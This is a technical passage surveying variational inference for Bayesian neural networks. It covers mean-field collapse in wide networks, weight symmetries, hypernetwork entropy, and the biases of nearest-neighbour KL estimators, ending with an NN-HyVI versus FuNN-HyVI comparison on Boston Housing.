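$$\mathbb E[f(x)]=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^M\mathbb E[v_m]\;\mathbb E[\phi(w_m\!\cdot x+b_m)],$$

where the expectations separate because the weights are independent. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are centred on zero, the second factor is zero because $\phi$ is odd. To change the mean prediction, training must therefore shift the means in both layers, and the KL term includes half the squared length of the vector of means. For $D$ inputs this leads to

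$$\lvert\mathbb E[f(x)]\rvert\le\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

With a divergence of 20 nats from the prior and a single input between −1 and 1, the mean prediction can be at most 0.19 from zero at a width of 10,000 and 0.019 at a width of a million, while the targets are 1 and −1. A similar bound applies to the variance. With Gaussian noise, the expected log likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the prediction, so the possible gain in fit shrinks to zero as the width grows, and the divergence from the prior shrinks with it.

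In Coker and colleagues' experiments, the collapse occurred at smaller widths than the bound guarantees. For two observations at 1 and −1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width passed 1,000. On two public data sets and several synthetic ones, the error of tanh networks rose with width.

The same trade-off can produce both overpruning and this collapse. In the earlier calculation, dividing the hidden layer's sum by $\sqrt M$ changes the best variance for an idle unit's outgoing weight to $s^2=1/(1+2000/M)$. If all the units are idle, together they give each prediction a variance of $0.5s^2$. This is 0.012 for 50 units and 0.25 for 2,000, and it approaches the prior's value of 0.5 as $M$ grows. Parameter entropy is high in both the narrow network and the very wide one, but idle units barely affect the narrow network's predictions, while they make the very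 wide network's predictions vary almost as much as if there were no data, even at the training inputs.

The result depends on the activation being odd. With ReLU units, the average activation under the prior is not zero and depends on the input. Shifting the mean of every outgoing weight by $1/\sqrt M$ raises the total KL divergence from the prior by only half a nat, whatever the width $M$, and adds that average activation to the mean prediction. Coker and colleagues built a data set close to the resulting curve, and a ReLU network about four million units wide did not return to the prior on it. On their other data sets, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse, but it was unclear whether a return to the prior was the reason. They also say that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width, and the bounds get looser with depth.

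Many people multiply the KL term by a factor below one, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this may partly undo the excessive pull towards the prior. Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, varied this factor and other training settings on two synthetic data sets. Many of the settings interacted in their effects on accuracy and on the quality of the uncertainty intervals, so probably no single factor works everywhere.

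### What redundancy adds to the bound

Kurle and colleagues asked why the mean-field optimum collapses. They compare a mean-field distribution $q_0$ with a distribution $q_{\text{mix}}$ that they build from the same parameters by averaging over all the changes of weights that leave the likelihood the same. Under conditions that hold for permutations and for shifts along redundant directions, the two have the same expected log likelihood. Their ELBOs then differ only through the KL term:

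$$\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q_{\text{mix}}).$$

Kurle and colleagues call this the invariance gap. For shifts along redundant directions, the gap is the penalty from the previous section, which pulls the weights back towards the prior.

To see how strong the pull is, they use a linear model that predicts the average of $K$ weights. Each weight has prior variance $K$, which gives the prediction a prior standard deviation of 1 for every $K$. There are ten observations, all equal to 1, with noise variance 0.059. Their formulas give these values:

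| Number of weights | Standard deviation of prediction, exact posterior | Standard deviation of prediction, best mean-field fit | Invariance gap if a mean-field distribution matched the exact predictions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.235 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.608 | 206 |
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 2,074 |

The data can justify a divergence of at most 171 nats here, by the same argument that gave 20 nats above. With 84 or more weights, a mean-field distribution with the correct predictions would have a lower ELBO than the prior. Such a distribution exists for every $K$, so the collapse comes from the objective rather than the variational family. Kurle and colleagues use this point to reconcile the collapse with an earlier proof that mean-field networks with at least two hidden layers can approximate any posterior over function values. The proof shows that a good approximation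 exists, but not that training will produce it.

Each weight's distribution under the exact posterior of this model also looks much like its prior. With 1,000 weights, each keeps 99.9% of its prior variance, and the correlation between any two is about −0.001. Together, those half a million correlations reduce the standard deviation of the average from 1 to 0.076. A mean-field distribution with the same individual variances omits the correlations, and so loses almost all of the data's effect on the spread of the prediction.

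Kobialka and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks in 2026. Near a trained network with Gaussian noise, the precision matrix of the posterior is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top J+\frac1{\tau^2}I,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ is the prior variance. In any direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order, the first term is zero and the posterior variance equals the prior variance. They call this prior conformity. To check whether it means that large networks ignore the data, they sampled the posteriors of two networks of different sizes that both predicted well. Many individual weights had distributions close to the prior, but the covariance matrices were full of structure, and there was no sign that the posteriors ignored the data.

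Under exact inference, the posterior also returns to the prior in redundant directions. The mean-field error arises because the approximation treats each weight separately, although most weights contribute both to redundant directions and to directions that affect the fit. Kobialka and colleagues also saw the sampler recover more varied functions as they widened ReLU networks. They leave open whether the smoother posterior of a wide network makes its functions easier to explore or the extra variety comes from having more parameters.

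### Reordered copies of the same network

Reordering a network's hidden units produces equivalent copies of the same solution. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that variational inference with a single Gaussian will settle on one copy and ignore the rest, which would not harm the predictions. They fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two Gaussians, each with standard deviation 1, starting exactly on one of them. When the two centres were less than about 5 apart, the fitted Gaussian moved to the midpoint and became wider than either component.

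The midpoint between two equivalent copies of a neural network's weights can compute a different function. A network that computes $\lvert x\rvert$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has incoming weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives −1 and 1, and at the midpoint both weights are zero, so the output is zero everywhere. Gelberg and colleagues show that equivalent copies do lie close together in networks with one wide hidden layer. This is plausible because among many units some pair will have similar weights, and swapping that pair moves the weight vector only slightly.

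Gelberg and colleagues average the approximate posterior over all orderings of the hidden units. This leaves the expected log likelihood unchanged and raises the entropy, which removes the penalty for staying near one ordering (148 nats for fifty units). The penalty is zero when the approximate posterior equals the prior, so ordinary training is biased towards the prior. Averaging corrects this bias. Summing over all orderings is impossible in practice, so they estimate the new entropy term from randomly drawn permutations. They report better predictions and a higher ELBO than with ordinary mean-field training. The extra entropy adds no new predictors, but it changes which distribution training selects. The method handles only permutations, not rescaling or directions that are redundant only on the training data.

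### A hypernetwork trained for accuracy and entropy

Lior Deutsch made entropy an explicit goal in *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, published in 2018. His hypernetwork $G$ turns noise $z$ into the weights of a classifier, and he trained it to minimize

$$L=\lambda\,\mathbb E_z\bigl[\mathcal L(G(z))\bigr]-H\bigl[G(z)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's average loss on the data and $H$ is the entropy of the generated weights. When $\mathcal L$ is the negative log likelihood per example and $\lambda$ equals the number of training examples, this is the negative ELBO without the prior. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on accuracy and a smaller one puts more on entropy.

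Deutsch warned that more entropy "may not always translate to an increase in diversity", because two different weight vectors can compute the same function. The risk is greater here than in ordinary variational inference because the loss has no prior, so a hypernetwork could raise the entropy without limit just by rescaling ReLU units.

He dealt with this by gauge fixing, a term from physics. Before measuring the entropy, he replaced each generated weight vector with a standard representative of all the vectors related to it by a symmetry. For the equivalent ReLU pairs (2, 3), (6, 1) and (0.1, 60) from the previous section, fixing the incoming weight at 1 turns all three into (1, 6). In the full network, a filter is the set of incoming weights and bias of one unit. In every layer but the last, he rescaled each filter so that its sum of squares equaled the number of weights in it, and compensated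 in the layer above. He also made the output biases sum to zero, which fixes the constant that softmax ignores. He did not sort the filters to remove permutations, because sorting was awkward to implement and he thought a continuous generator was unlikely to produce discrete swaps.

The main experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The classifier had four layers and 20,018 weights, all generated by a hypernetwork from 300 random numbers. The hypernetwork had 633,640 parameters. One part of it turned the random numbers into a 15-number code for each filter, treating the whole last layer as one filter, and a separate small network for each layer turned the codes into weights. The generated weight vectors therefore lay on a surface of at most 300 dimensions in a 20,018-dimensional space, where their ordinary differential entropy would be minus infinity. Deutsch instead measured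 entropy along the surface, using nearest-neighbour distances in batches of 32 generated networks. For most of the analysis he set $\lambda$ to 1,000. Because MNIST has 60,000 training images, this made entropy count about sixty times as much as usual relative to the data.

Several results suggest that the generated networks were not all the same. Accuracy fell along the straight line between two generated weight vectors, but it stayed high for weights generated from points between the two corresponding noise vectors. The hypernetwork had therefore learned more than random noise around one solution. Majority votes of 200 generated networks averaged 99.14% accuracy on the validation images, higher than a typical single generated network. An earlier method that models weights with normalizing flows reached 99.28% in the same test. However, an ordinary network of this design exceeds 99% by itself,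 so MNIST leaves little room for diversity to improve accuracy.

Deutsch also noticed that, mainly in the first layer, some filters varied a great deal between samples while others hardly varied. He suspected that a hypernetwork could concentrate its diversity in a few filters and cancel their effect with very small weights in the next layer, but he did not measure whether this had happened. If it had, these filters would be like the switched-off units that Trippe and Turner found, which had wide distributions over their incoming weights and an outgoing weight near zero.

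### What gauge fixing cannot remove

Gauge fixing does not prevent this cancellation. In the third layer of Deutsch's classifier, each of the eight units has 785 incoming weights and only ten outgoing ones. The constraint fixes the length of a unit's incoming vector at 28, so the vector cannot shrink, but its direction remains free. The same unit can therefore have incoming vectors about 40 apart in two networks. If its ten outgoing weights are close to zero in both, the networks still compute almost the same function, but the large distance between their weight vectors increases an entropy based on such distances.

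Gauge fixing removes only symmetries that hold exactly at every input. A nearly cancelled filter is only approximately redundant, and a ReLU unit that is inactive on all the training data is redundant only on that data, so neither gives an exact symmetry to remove. Deutsch's version also counts reordered copies of a network as different.

The choice of representative matters too, and Deutsch asked whether some choices would train better than others. Pal and Rai gave a partial answer for the Laplace approximation. They define a family of rules, ranging from one that sets the length of each unit's incoming weights to 1, through one that balances incoming and outgoing weights, to one that sets the length of the outgoing weights to 1. Each rule removes the dependence on scale, but a Gaussian prior on the rescaled weights means something different under each, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing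 a prior. Using the estimated evidence, they selected the balanced rule for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and a rule between balanced and incoming-normalized for a smaller network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

Pal and Rai's experiments show how much an arbitrary scale can affect reported uncertainty. They rescaled the Fashion-MNIST network in 20 ways that left its function unchanged, and fitted the standard Laplace approximation each time. The chosen prior precision varied by a factor of four, and some predicted class probabilities differed by as much as 0.26. When they rescaled to a standard representative before fitting, the differences vanished to numerical precision. On CIFAR-10, the standard method was far underconfident, with an average confidence of 53% at an accuracy of 77%. Standardizing before fitting raised the confidence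 to 64% and left the accuracy almost unchanged. For larger networks on CIFAR-100, they applied the method only to the last layer. Training had already produced well-balanced weights there, and standardizing brought no improvement. The method does not handle permutations or units that the next layer cancels.

*A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (Deutsch, Nijkamp and Yang, 2019) proposes avoiding all of these redundancies by measuring the entropy of the generated networks' outputs, joined into one long vector over many inputs, instead of the entropy of their weights. Networks that compute the same function then count as the same, whether their weights differ because of a symmetry or a cancelled filter.

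They also compared hypernetworks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without an entropy term, using majority votes of ten sampled networks:

| Classifier | Entropy term | Average accuracy of single networks | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | No | 76.26% | 76.47% |
| LeNet | Yes | 72.34% | 78.21% |
| ResNet-32 | No | 88.20% | 88.26% |
| ResNet-32 | Yes | 83.61% | 90.37% |

Without the entropy term, voting hardly helped, so the ten networks must have made nearly the same mistakes. With it, single networks were four to five points worse, but voting added about six points or more. The term therefore produced networks that predicted differently. Ten networks taken from an ordinary training run still did better, with majority-vote accuracies of 80.60% and 94.96%. Deutsch and colleagues do not make clear which entropy they used in the comparison. They cite the formula for the entropy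 of outputs but describe the effect as greater diversity in the weights.

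## Estimating entropy and divergence from samples

Training a hypernetwork with the ELBO requires the KL divergence from the prior, and comparing trained hypernetworks by entropy requires $H(q)$. Because a hypernetwork supplies samples but no density, Pequignot and colleagues estimate both quantities from the distances between samples, first in parameter space and then in predictor space. Their estimators are simple and standard, but in hundreds of dimensions they can be wrong by hundreds of nats. For a hypernetwork with few noise inputs, the true values are infinite.

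### Density from the distance to a neighbour

Samples lie close together where the density is high. Draw $N$ weight vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ from $q$, each with $d$ weights, and let $r_k(\theta_i)$ be the Euclidean distance from $\theta_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the others. The ball of that radius around $\theta_i$ contains $k$ of the other $N-1$ samples, so its probability is roughly $k/(N-1)$. Dividing by its volume gives a density:

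$$\hat q(\theta_i)=\frac{k}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{c_d\,r_k(\theta_i)^d},\qquad c_d=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}.$$

Here $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Entropy is minus the average log density, which leads to the estimator

$$\hat H_k=\ln N-\psi(k)+\ln c_d+\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^N\ln r_k(\theta_i).$$

The digamma function $\psi(k)$ appears in place of $\ln k$ because the probability inside the ball varies from sample to sample, and the average of its logarithm is lower than the logarithm of its average. For $k=1$ the correction is 0.58 nats. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, call this correction crucial for small fixed $k$, which is the usual choice in practice.

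For the KL divergence, draw $M$ weight vectors from the prior as well, and let $s_k(\theta_i)$ be the distance from $\theta_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among those. The same reasoning estimates the prior density at $\theta_i$ as $k/(M c_d s_k^d)$. In the ratio of the two densities $k$ and $c_d$ cancel, so that

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_k=\ln\frac{M}{N-1}+\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\frac{s_k(\theta_i)}{r_k(\theta_i)}.$$

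The digamma corrections cancel too, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Fixed-k Nearest Neighbor Density Functional Estimators* (2016) notes. If $q$ equals the prior and $M=N$, the nearest prior draw is about as far from $\theta_i$ as the nearest draw from $q$, and the estimate is close to zero. If $q$ is concentrated where the prior is sparse, the nearest prior draw is much further away and the estimate is large. Statisticians still use this estimator widely, according to *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026). Pequignot and colleagues used $k=1$ and 500 draws from each distribution at every training step, and 1,000 draws for the entropies they report.

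The factor $d$ makes both estimators very sensitive to distance. In one dimension, increasing every $r_k$ by 1% adds 0.01 nats to the estimated entropy. The network used for the Boston Housing data has 13 inputs, 50 hidden units and 751 weights, so the same increase adds 7.5 nats.

### Predictors as vectors of outputs

Since the KL estimator uses only distances, Pequignot and colleagues could swap the distance between weight vectors for their distance between predictors under an input distribution $\nu$, known as the $L_2(\nu)$ distance. For the real data sets, $\nu$ was uniform over a box that spans the range of each feature in the training data. To approximate the distance, they drew $T$ inputs $\mathcal X=(X_1,\dots,X_T)$ from $\nu$ and evaluated each predictor at all of them, which turns a predictor $f$ into a vector $f^{\mathcal X}$ of $T$ outputs. Then

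$$\|f-g\|_{L_2(\nu)}\approx\frac1{\sqrt T}\,\bigl\|f^{\mathcal X}-g^{\mathcal X}\bigr\|_2 .$$

The estimators for predictors apply the earlier formulas to these vectors, with $T$ in place of $d$, and average over draws of the inputs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}{}_k^{\nu}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal X}\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_k\bigl(\tilde F^{\mathcal X},\tilde G^{\mathcal X}\bigr),\qquad \hat H_k^{\nu}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal X}\,\hat H_k\bigl(\tilde F^{\mathcal X}\bigr)-\tfrac12\ln T .$$

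$\tilde F$ and $\tilde G$ are the two sets of sampled predictors. $T$ was 200 for the real data and 50 for a synthetic example. Each training step used one new set of inputs, while the reported entropies are averages over 100 sets of inputs.

As $T$ grows, the ratio of distances approaches the ratio of the $L_2(\nu)$ distances, but the formula still multiplies the logarithm of this ratio by $T$. Doubling $T$ therefore roughly doubles the estimated divergence between the same two distributions over predictors, and in training it doubles the weight of the divergence relative to the fit. The true divergence between the outputs never exceeds the divergence between the weights, so it cannot keep growing in proportion to $T$ if the divergence between the weights is finite.

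The last term in the entropy formula also looks wrong. It is meant to account for the factor $1/\sqrt T$ in the distance, but dividing all $T$ coordinates by $\sqrt T$ lowers differential entropy by $\tfrac T2\ln T$, not $\tfrac12\ln T$. For $T=200$, these are 530 and 2.6 nats. The difference is the same for every method, so it does not change rankings at a fixed $T$, but the sign of a predictor entropy has no meaning by itself.

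### Classifiers, kernels and gradients

Huszár describes an estimator that doesn't use neighbours and instead trains a classifier to distinguish draws from $q$ from draws from the prior. If the classifier gives $\theta$ a probability $D(\theta)$ of having come from $q$, then $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$ estimates the log ratio of the densities, and its average over $q$ estimates the KL divergence. Shi, Sun and Zhu (2017), in *Kernel Implicit Variational Inference*, point out that the classifier must be updated whenever $q$ changes, that it overfits when there are few samples for the number of dimensions, and that feeding it all the weights of even a moderate network takes too much computation. They instead fit the density ratio by kernel regression, which has a closed-form solution and a setting that trades bias against variance. They got a stable KL estimate from tens of samples or a hundred, although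 a stable estimate can still be biased.

Spectral methods estimate the gradient of the log density, which is enough for training but does not give a value for the entropy. An earlier nearest-neighbour method, which Pequignot and colleagues criticize, estimates the entropy of each weight separately and adds up the results. The one-dimensional estimates are accurate, but their sum ignores dependence between weights, so it is only an upper bound on the joint entropy.

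### All the mass on a five-dimensional surface

The hypernetworks of Pequignot and colleagues take five random numbers, pass them through layers of 20 and 40 units, and output all the weights of a predictor. The possible weight vectors should therefore form a set of at most five dimensions, but continuity alone does not guarantee this, since some continuous curves fill a whole square. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove that the outputs of a network built from affine maps and common activations such as ReLU lie in a countable union of manifolds with no more dimensions than the random input. If the input has fewer dimensions than the output, this union has zero volume in the output space.

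The differential entropy of the 751 weights is therefore minus infinity, as it was for Deutsch's hypernetwork. A Gaussian prior gives the set probability zero, so the KL divergence from the prior is infinite. The divergence is also infinite in predictor space as long as the prior spreads the outputs over all 200 dimensions, because the map from weights to outputs cannot raise the set's dimension.

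The estimators return finite numbers anyway, because distinct points always have a positive distance between them. Gao and colleagues give an example in two dimensions. A rectangle with sides $\ell$ and $1/\ell$ has area 1, so the uniform distribution on it has entropy zero for every $\ell$. But for any fixed number of samples, increasing $\ell$ can make the estimated entropy arbitrarily large. With a length of a million and a width of a millionth, each of 1,000 samples is typically hundreds of units from its nearest neighbor. These distances are too large to reflect the rectangle's width, and the estimate is about 20 nats.

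For a five-dimensional surface the estimate depends on the number of samples. The distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/5}$, so the estimated entropy changes as

$$\hat H_k\approx\text{constant}-\Bigl(\frac d5-1\Bigr)\ln N .$$

In 751 dimensions, each tenfold increase in the number of samples would lower the estimate by about 340 nats. At a fixed $N$, $k$ and $d$, $\hat H_k$ ranks distributions by the average log distance between nearest neighbours, which is a reasonable measure of how far apart the sampled networks are. However, HMC samples that fill all 751 dimensions get closer together much more slowly as their number grows, so a hypernetwork that ranks above HMC with 1,000 samples could rank below it with 100,000.

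Uppal, Boomsma and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Variational Inference for High-Dimensional Posteriors*, make the divergence finite by adding a little independent Gaussian noise to every weight that the hypernetwork generates. With five noise inputs and added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, their approximation to the entropy is

$$H(q)\approx\frac12\,\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ln\bigl(s_i(z)^2+\sigma^2\bigr)\Bigr]+(d-5)\ln\sigma+\text{constant},$$

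where the singular values $s_i(z)$ measure how far the weights move when the input $z$ changes slightly. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the second term goes to minus infinity. For 751 weights, each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ removes about 1,700 nats. This does no harm in training, because $\sigma$ is fixed and the term is the same for every hypernetwork in the family. Uppal and colleagues used the method on networks with tens of millions of weights. But if someone compares the resulting entropy with that of HMC samples, the outcome depends mainly on the chosen $\sigma$.

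Deutsch's entropy along the surface is finite, but it is measured over five-dimensional area, while HMC's is measured over 751-dimensional volume. The two are in different units, so they cannot be compared either. Adding noise inputs would not be enough to fix this, because the hypernetwork's layers of 20 and 40 units also limit the surface's dimension. Even in a wider hypernetwork, training might discard the extra noise. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) notes that a generator can easily learn to ignore noise that is not useful.

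### A thousand points in 751 dimensions

Sampling error would remain even if the hypernetwork filled the whole space. The following calculation, which has no published source, shows how large the error can be when the answer is known. Let $q$ and the prior $p$ both be Gaussians centred on zero, with variance $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ for every weight. Two independent draws from $q$ differ in each weight by an amount with variance $2\sigma_q^2$. A draw from $q$ and a draw from $p$ differ by an amount with variance $\sigma_q^2+\sigma_p^2$. Summing the squares over $d$ weights gives

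$$r^2\approx 2d\sigma_q^2,\qquad s^2\approx d(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_p^2).$$

In 751 dimensions the sums vary by only a few per cent, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart and even the nearest of 1,000 points is not much closer than a typical one. With $M=N$, the estimator becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac d2\ln\frac{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_p^2}{2\sigma_q^2},\qquad\text{while}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac d2\Bigl[\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}\Bigr].$$

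For $d=751$ these formulas give:

| Variance of $q$ relative to the prior | True KL divergence (nats) | Estimated KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 239 | 344 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 606 | −176 |
| 16 | 4,591 | −238 |

The nearest of 1,000 points is 5–7% closer than a typical one, which changes the −176 to about −160, but a true KL divergence is never negative.

The error also affects training. The true divergence is smallest when $q$ is as wide as the prior and rises steeply as $q$ widens further, whereas the estimate keeps falling. A hypernetwork trained on the estimate is therefore not penalized for becoming wider than the prior, and only the fit to the data limits its width. The same happens when $q$ is not Gaussian. In high dimensions a prior draw is nearly perpendicular to any given weight vector $\theta$, so $s^2\approx\|\theta\|^2+d\sigma_p^2$. Multiplying all the generated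 weights by a constant above 1 increases $r$ by that factor but $s$ by less, so the estimate falls. This may have contributed to the high parameter entropies that Pequignot and colleagues report for training on weights.

The entropy estimator works better in this example. By a similar calculation, estimating the entropy of the 751-dimensional Gaussian from 1,000 samples gives a value roughly 210 nats too high. This error is the same for every variance, because rescaling the samples changes the estimated and true entropies equally. The estimated difference in entropy between two such Gaussians is therefore correct. For distributions of different shapes, such as a correlated posterior and a five-dimensional surface, the errors may differ.

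One can exploit this in parameter space, where the prior density is known. The KL divergence is $-H(q)-\mathbb E_q[\ln p(\theta)]$, and only the first term requires a nearest-neighbour estimate, because the second can be averaged directly over the samples. In the example with four times the prior variance, this gives about 400 nats. The estimate is still too low, but it has the right sign and its minimum is at the correct width. In predictor space the prior density is not available, so the estimate has to use draws from both distributions.

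The published experiment contains impossible values of the same kind. In a supplement, Pequignot and colleagues estimated the divergence from the HMC predictors to those of the hypernetwork trained in predictor space. On four of the five data sets, the average estimate was negative, between −4.7 and −32.0 nats. With equal sample sizes, a negative estimate means that an HMC predictor was typically closer to its nearest counterpart from the hypernetwork than to the nearest other HMC predictor. This can happen if some of the hypernetwork's predictors lie near the middle of the HMC samples, because in high dimensions the middle of a cloud of points is closer to each point than the points are to each other, by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

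### How many samples would be enough

Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, bound the bias of this KL estimator. For smooth densities in $d$ dimensions with tails like a Gaussian's, and equal sample sizes, the bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/(d+2)}\ln N$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many samples in five dimensions and about $10^{113}$ times as many in 751. They also prove that no other estimator based on samples alone has a much better guarantee over the same class of distributions.

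Estimation problems start at far lower dimensions. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) reports that bias generally keeps the standard entropy estimator from reaching the best attainable accuracy in four or more dimensions, though a weighted average over several values of $k$ can help. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found that the KL estimator was reliable on a set of binary images in about 6 to 15 dimensions, but its estimates were noticeably too low in higher dimensions.

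*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that, without assumptions about the distributions, samples cannot provide a large lower bound on divergence that holds with high confidence. Suppose one knows the first distribution completely and has $N$ draws from the second. The second might contain a copy of the first with weight $1/N$. The divergence would then be at most $\ln N$, yet all $N$ draws would miss the copy at least a quarter of the time. A bound that is valid for every pair of distributions must also hold in this case, so it can rarely exceed $\ln N$, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 draws. The theorem does not apply when the second distribution is a prior with a known density.

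The sample size needed for density estimation generally grows exponentially with the dimension, but *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) suggests using known or inferable structure to reduce the effective dimension. Changing the metric is another option, because the nearest-neighbour estimate of KL divergence depends on the metric even though the true divergence does not. *Direct Density-Derivative Estimation and Its Application in KL-Divergence Approximation* (2014) reports that a suitable local metric makes the estimate much more accurate for nearly Gaussian densities.

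The simplest way to reduce the dimension is to look at one input at a time. Pequignot and colleagues also applied the entropy estimator to 1,000 predictions at a single input. Each prediction is a single number, so 1,000 samples are plenty, and five noise inputs are more than enough to give the predictions a density. These single-input entropies ignore how predictions at different inputs vary together, but they are much more reliable than the joint entropies over 751 weights or 200 outputs.

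## The hypernetwork experiment that compared the two spaces

Pequignot and colleagues trained the same hypernetwork twice on the same data with the same prior. They measured the divergence from the prior in parameter space for NN-HyVI and in predictor space for FuNN-HyVI. They compared both with HMC on five regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public benchmark collection. Each predictor had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the hypernetwork generated all the predictor's weights from five random numbers. The results here come from the October 2020 version of the paper, which they revised in September 2023.

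### Two versions of one training step

A training step of NN-HyVI runs as follows:

1. Draw 500 noise vectors and pass them through the hypernetwork to get 500 weight vectors.
2. Draw another 500 weight vectors from the prior.
3. For each generated vector $\theta_i$, find the distance $r_i$ to the nearest other generated vector and the distance $s_i$ to the nearest prior draw. Estimate the KL divergence from these distances.
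4. Average the log likelihood of the training data over generated networks.
5. Adjust the hypernetwork by gradient ascent on the average log likelihood minus the estimated divergence.

FuNN-HyVI changes only the third step. It draws 200 fresh inputs from $\nu$, runs all 1,000 networks on them, and measures distances between the vectors of 200 outputs. The prior predictors are networks with weights drawn from the prior, so the method doesn't need an explicit prior over functions. This matters because a divergence between distributions over functions seldom has a usable formula, a difficulty that *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) still describes.

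Leaving out constants, the two objectives are

$$\hat L_{\text{NN}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_i)+\frac dN\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\frac{r_i}{s_i},\qquad
\hat L_{\text{FuNN}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_i)+\frac TN\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\frac{r_i^{\mathcal X}}{s_i^{\mathcal X}}.$$

The superscript $\mathcal X$ marks distances between outputs at the sampled inputs. In both versions, the second term pushes each generated network away from its nearest neighbour and pulls it towards the nearest prior draw. NN-HyVI can increase the distance between networks by changing weights that have no effect on the outputs. Such changes do not increase the distance in FuNN-HyVI, because two networks with the same outputs at the sampled inputs are at distance zero, whatever their weights.

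On the Boston Housing data, where the predictor has 751 weights, doubling every $r_i$ while the $s_i$ stay fixed would raise the NN-HyVI objective by $751\ln2$, or 521 nats. That would offset a loss of about one nat of log likelihood for each of the 506 houses in the data set. In FuNN-HyVI, doubling the distances between outputs would raise the objective by $200\ln2$, or 139 nats. The two runs therefore differ both in the space where the divergence is measured and in how much the divergence counts relative to the fit. Running FuNN-HyVI with 751 inputs per step would give the logarithms in the two objectives the same multiplier, but the distances inside them would still behave differently.

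Working with predictors need not take more computation than working with parameters for a network this small. Each step compares about 375,000 pairs of networks, which takes about 280 million coordinate differences in parameter space. Predictor space needs only 75 million because its vectors are shorter, but running 1,000 networks on 200 inputs adds about 140 million multiplications. These counts leave out the gradients and the likelihood, and the balance would be different for a deep network, where each weight may be used in many multiplications per input.

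### Boston Housing, converted into distances

After training, Pequignot and colleagues estimated both entropies from 1,000 sampled networks per method. On Boston Housing, NN-HyVI had the highest parameter entropy and the lowest predictor entropy, and FuNN-HyVI had the reverse. The same reversal occurred on all five data sets, with HMC always between the two methods.

Entropies in hundreds of dimensions are hard to picture, but the estimator's formula can be run backwards to recover the distances it was given. With $k=1$, $N=1{,}000$ and $d=751$ it reduces to

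$$\hat H\approx-1417+751\times(\text{average of }\ln r_i).$$

HMC's entropy of 971 nats therefore corresponds to an average log distance of 3.18, or a typical distance of 24. The same can be done for predictors with $T=200$, dividing by $\sqrt{200}$ to turn the distance between output vectors into a root-mean-square difference per input. The distances in this table are calculated from the published entropies in this way:

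| Boston Housing | Parameter entropy (nats) | Distance to nearest weight vector | Predictor entropy (nats) | Difference from nearest predictor, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 971 | 24 | −51 | 0.19 |
| NN-HyVI | 1,564 | 53 | −413 | 0.03 |
| FuNN-HyVI | 420 | 12 | 317 | 1.17 |

The absolute values in the last column depend on the questionable $\tfrac12\ln T$ term and on the units of the outputs, but the ratios between methods do not. The nearest networks from NN-HyVI are 4.6 times as far apart in weights as those from FuNN-HyVI, but their predictions are only about 1/38 as far apart. This is the clearest result of the experiment. Both methods use the same hypernetwork design and the same number of noise inputs, so errors that depend only on sample size and dimension should affect their results about equally.

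For comparison, two draws from the prior are about 27 apart. The HMC samples are nearly as spread out, which fits the prior conformity that Kobialka and colleagues describe.

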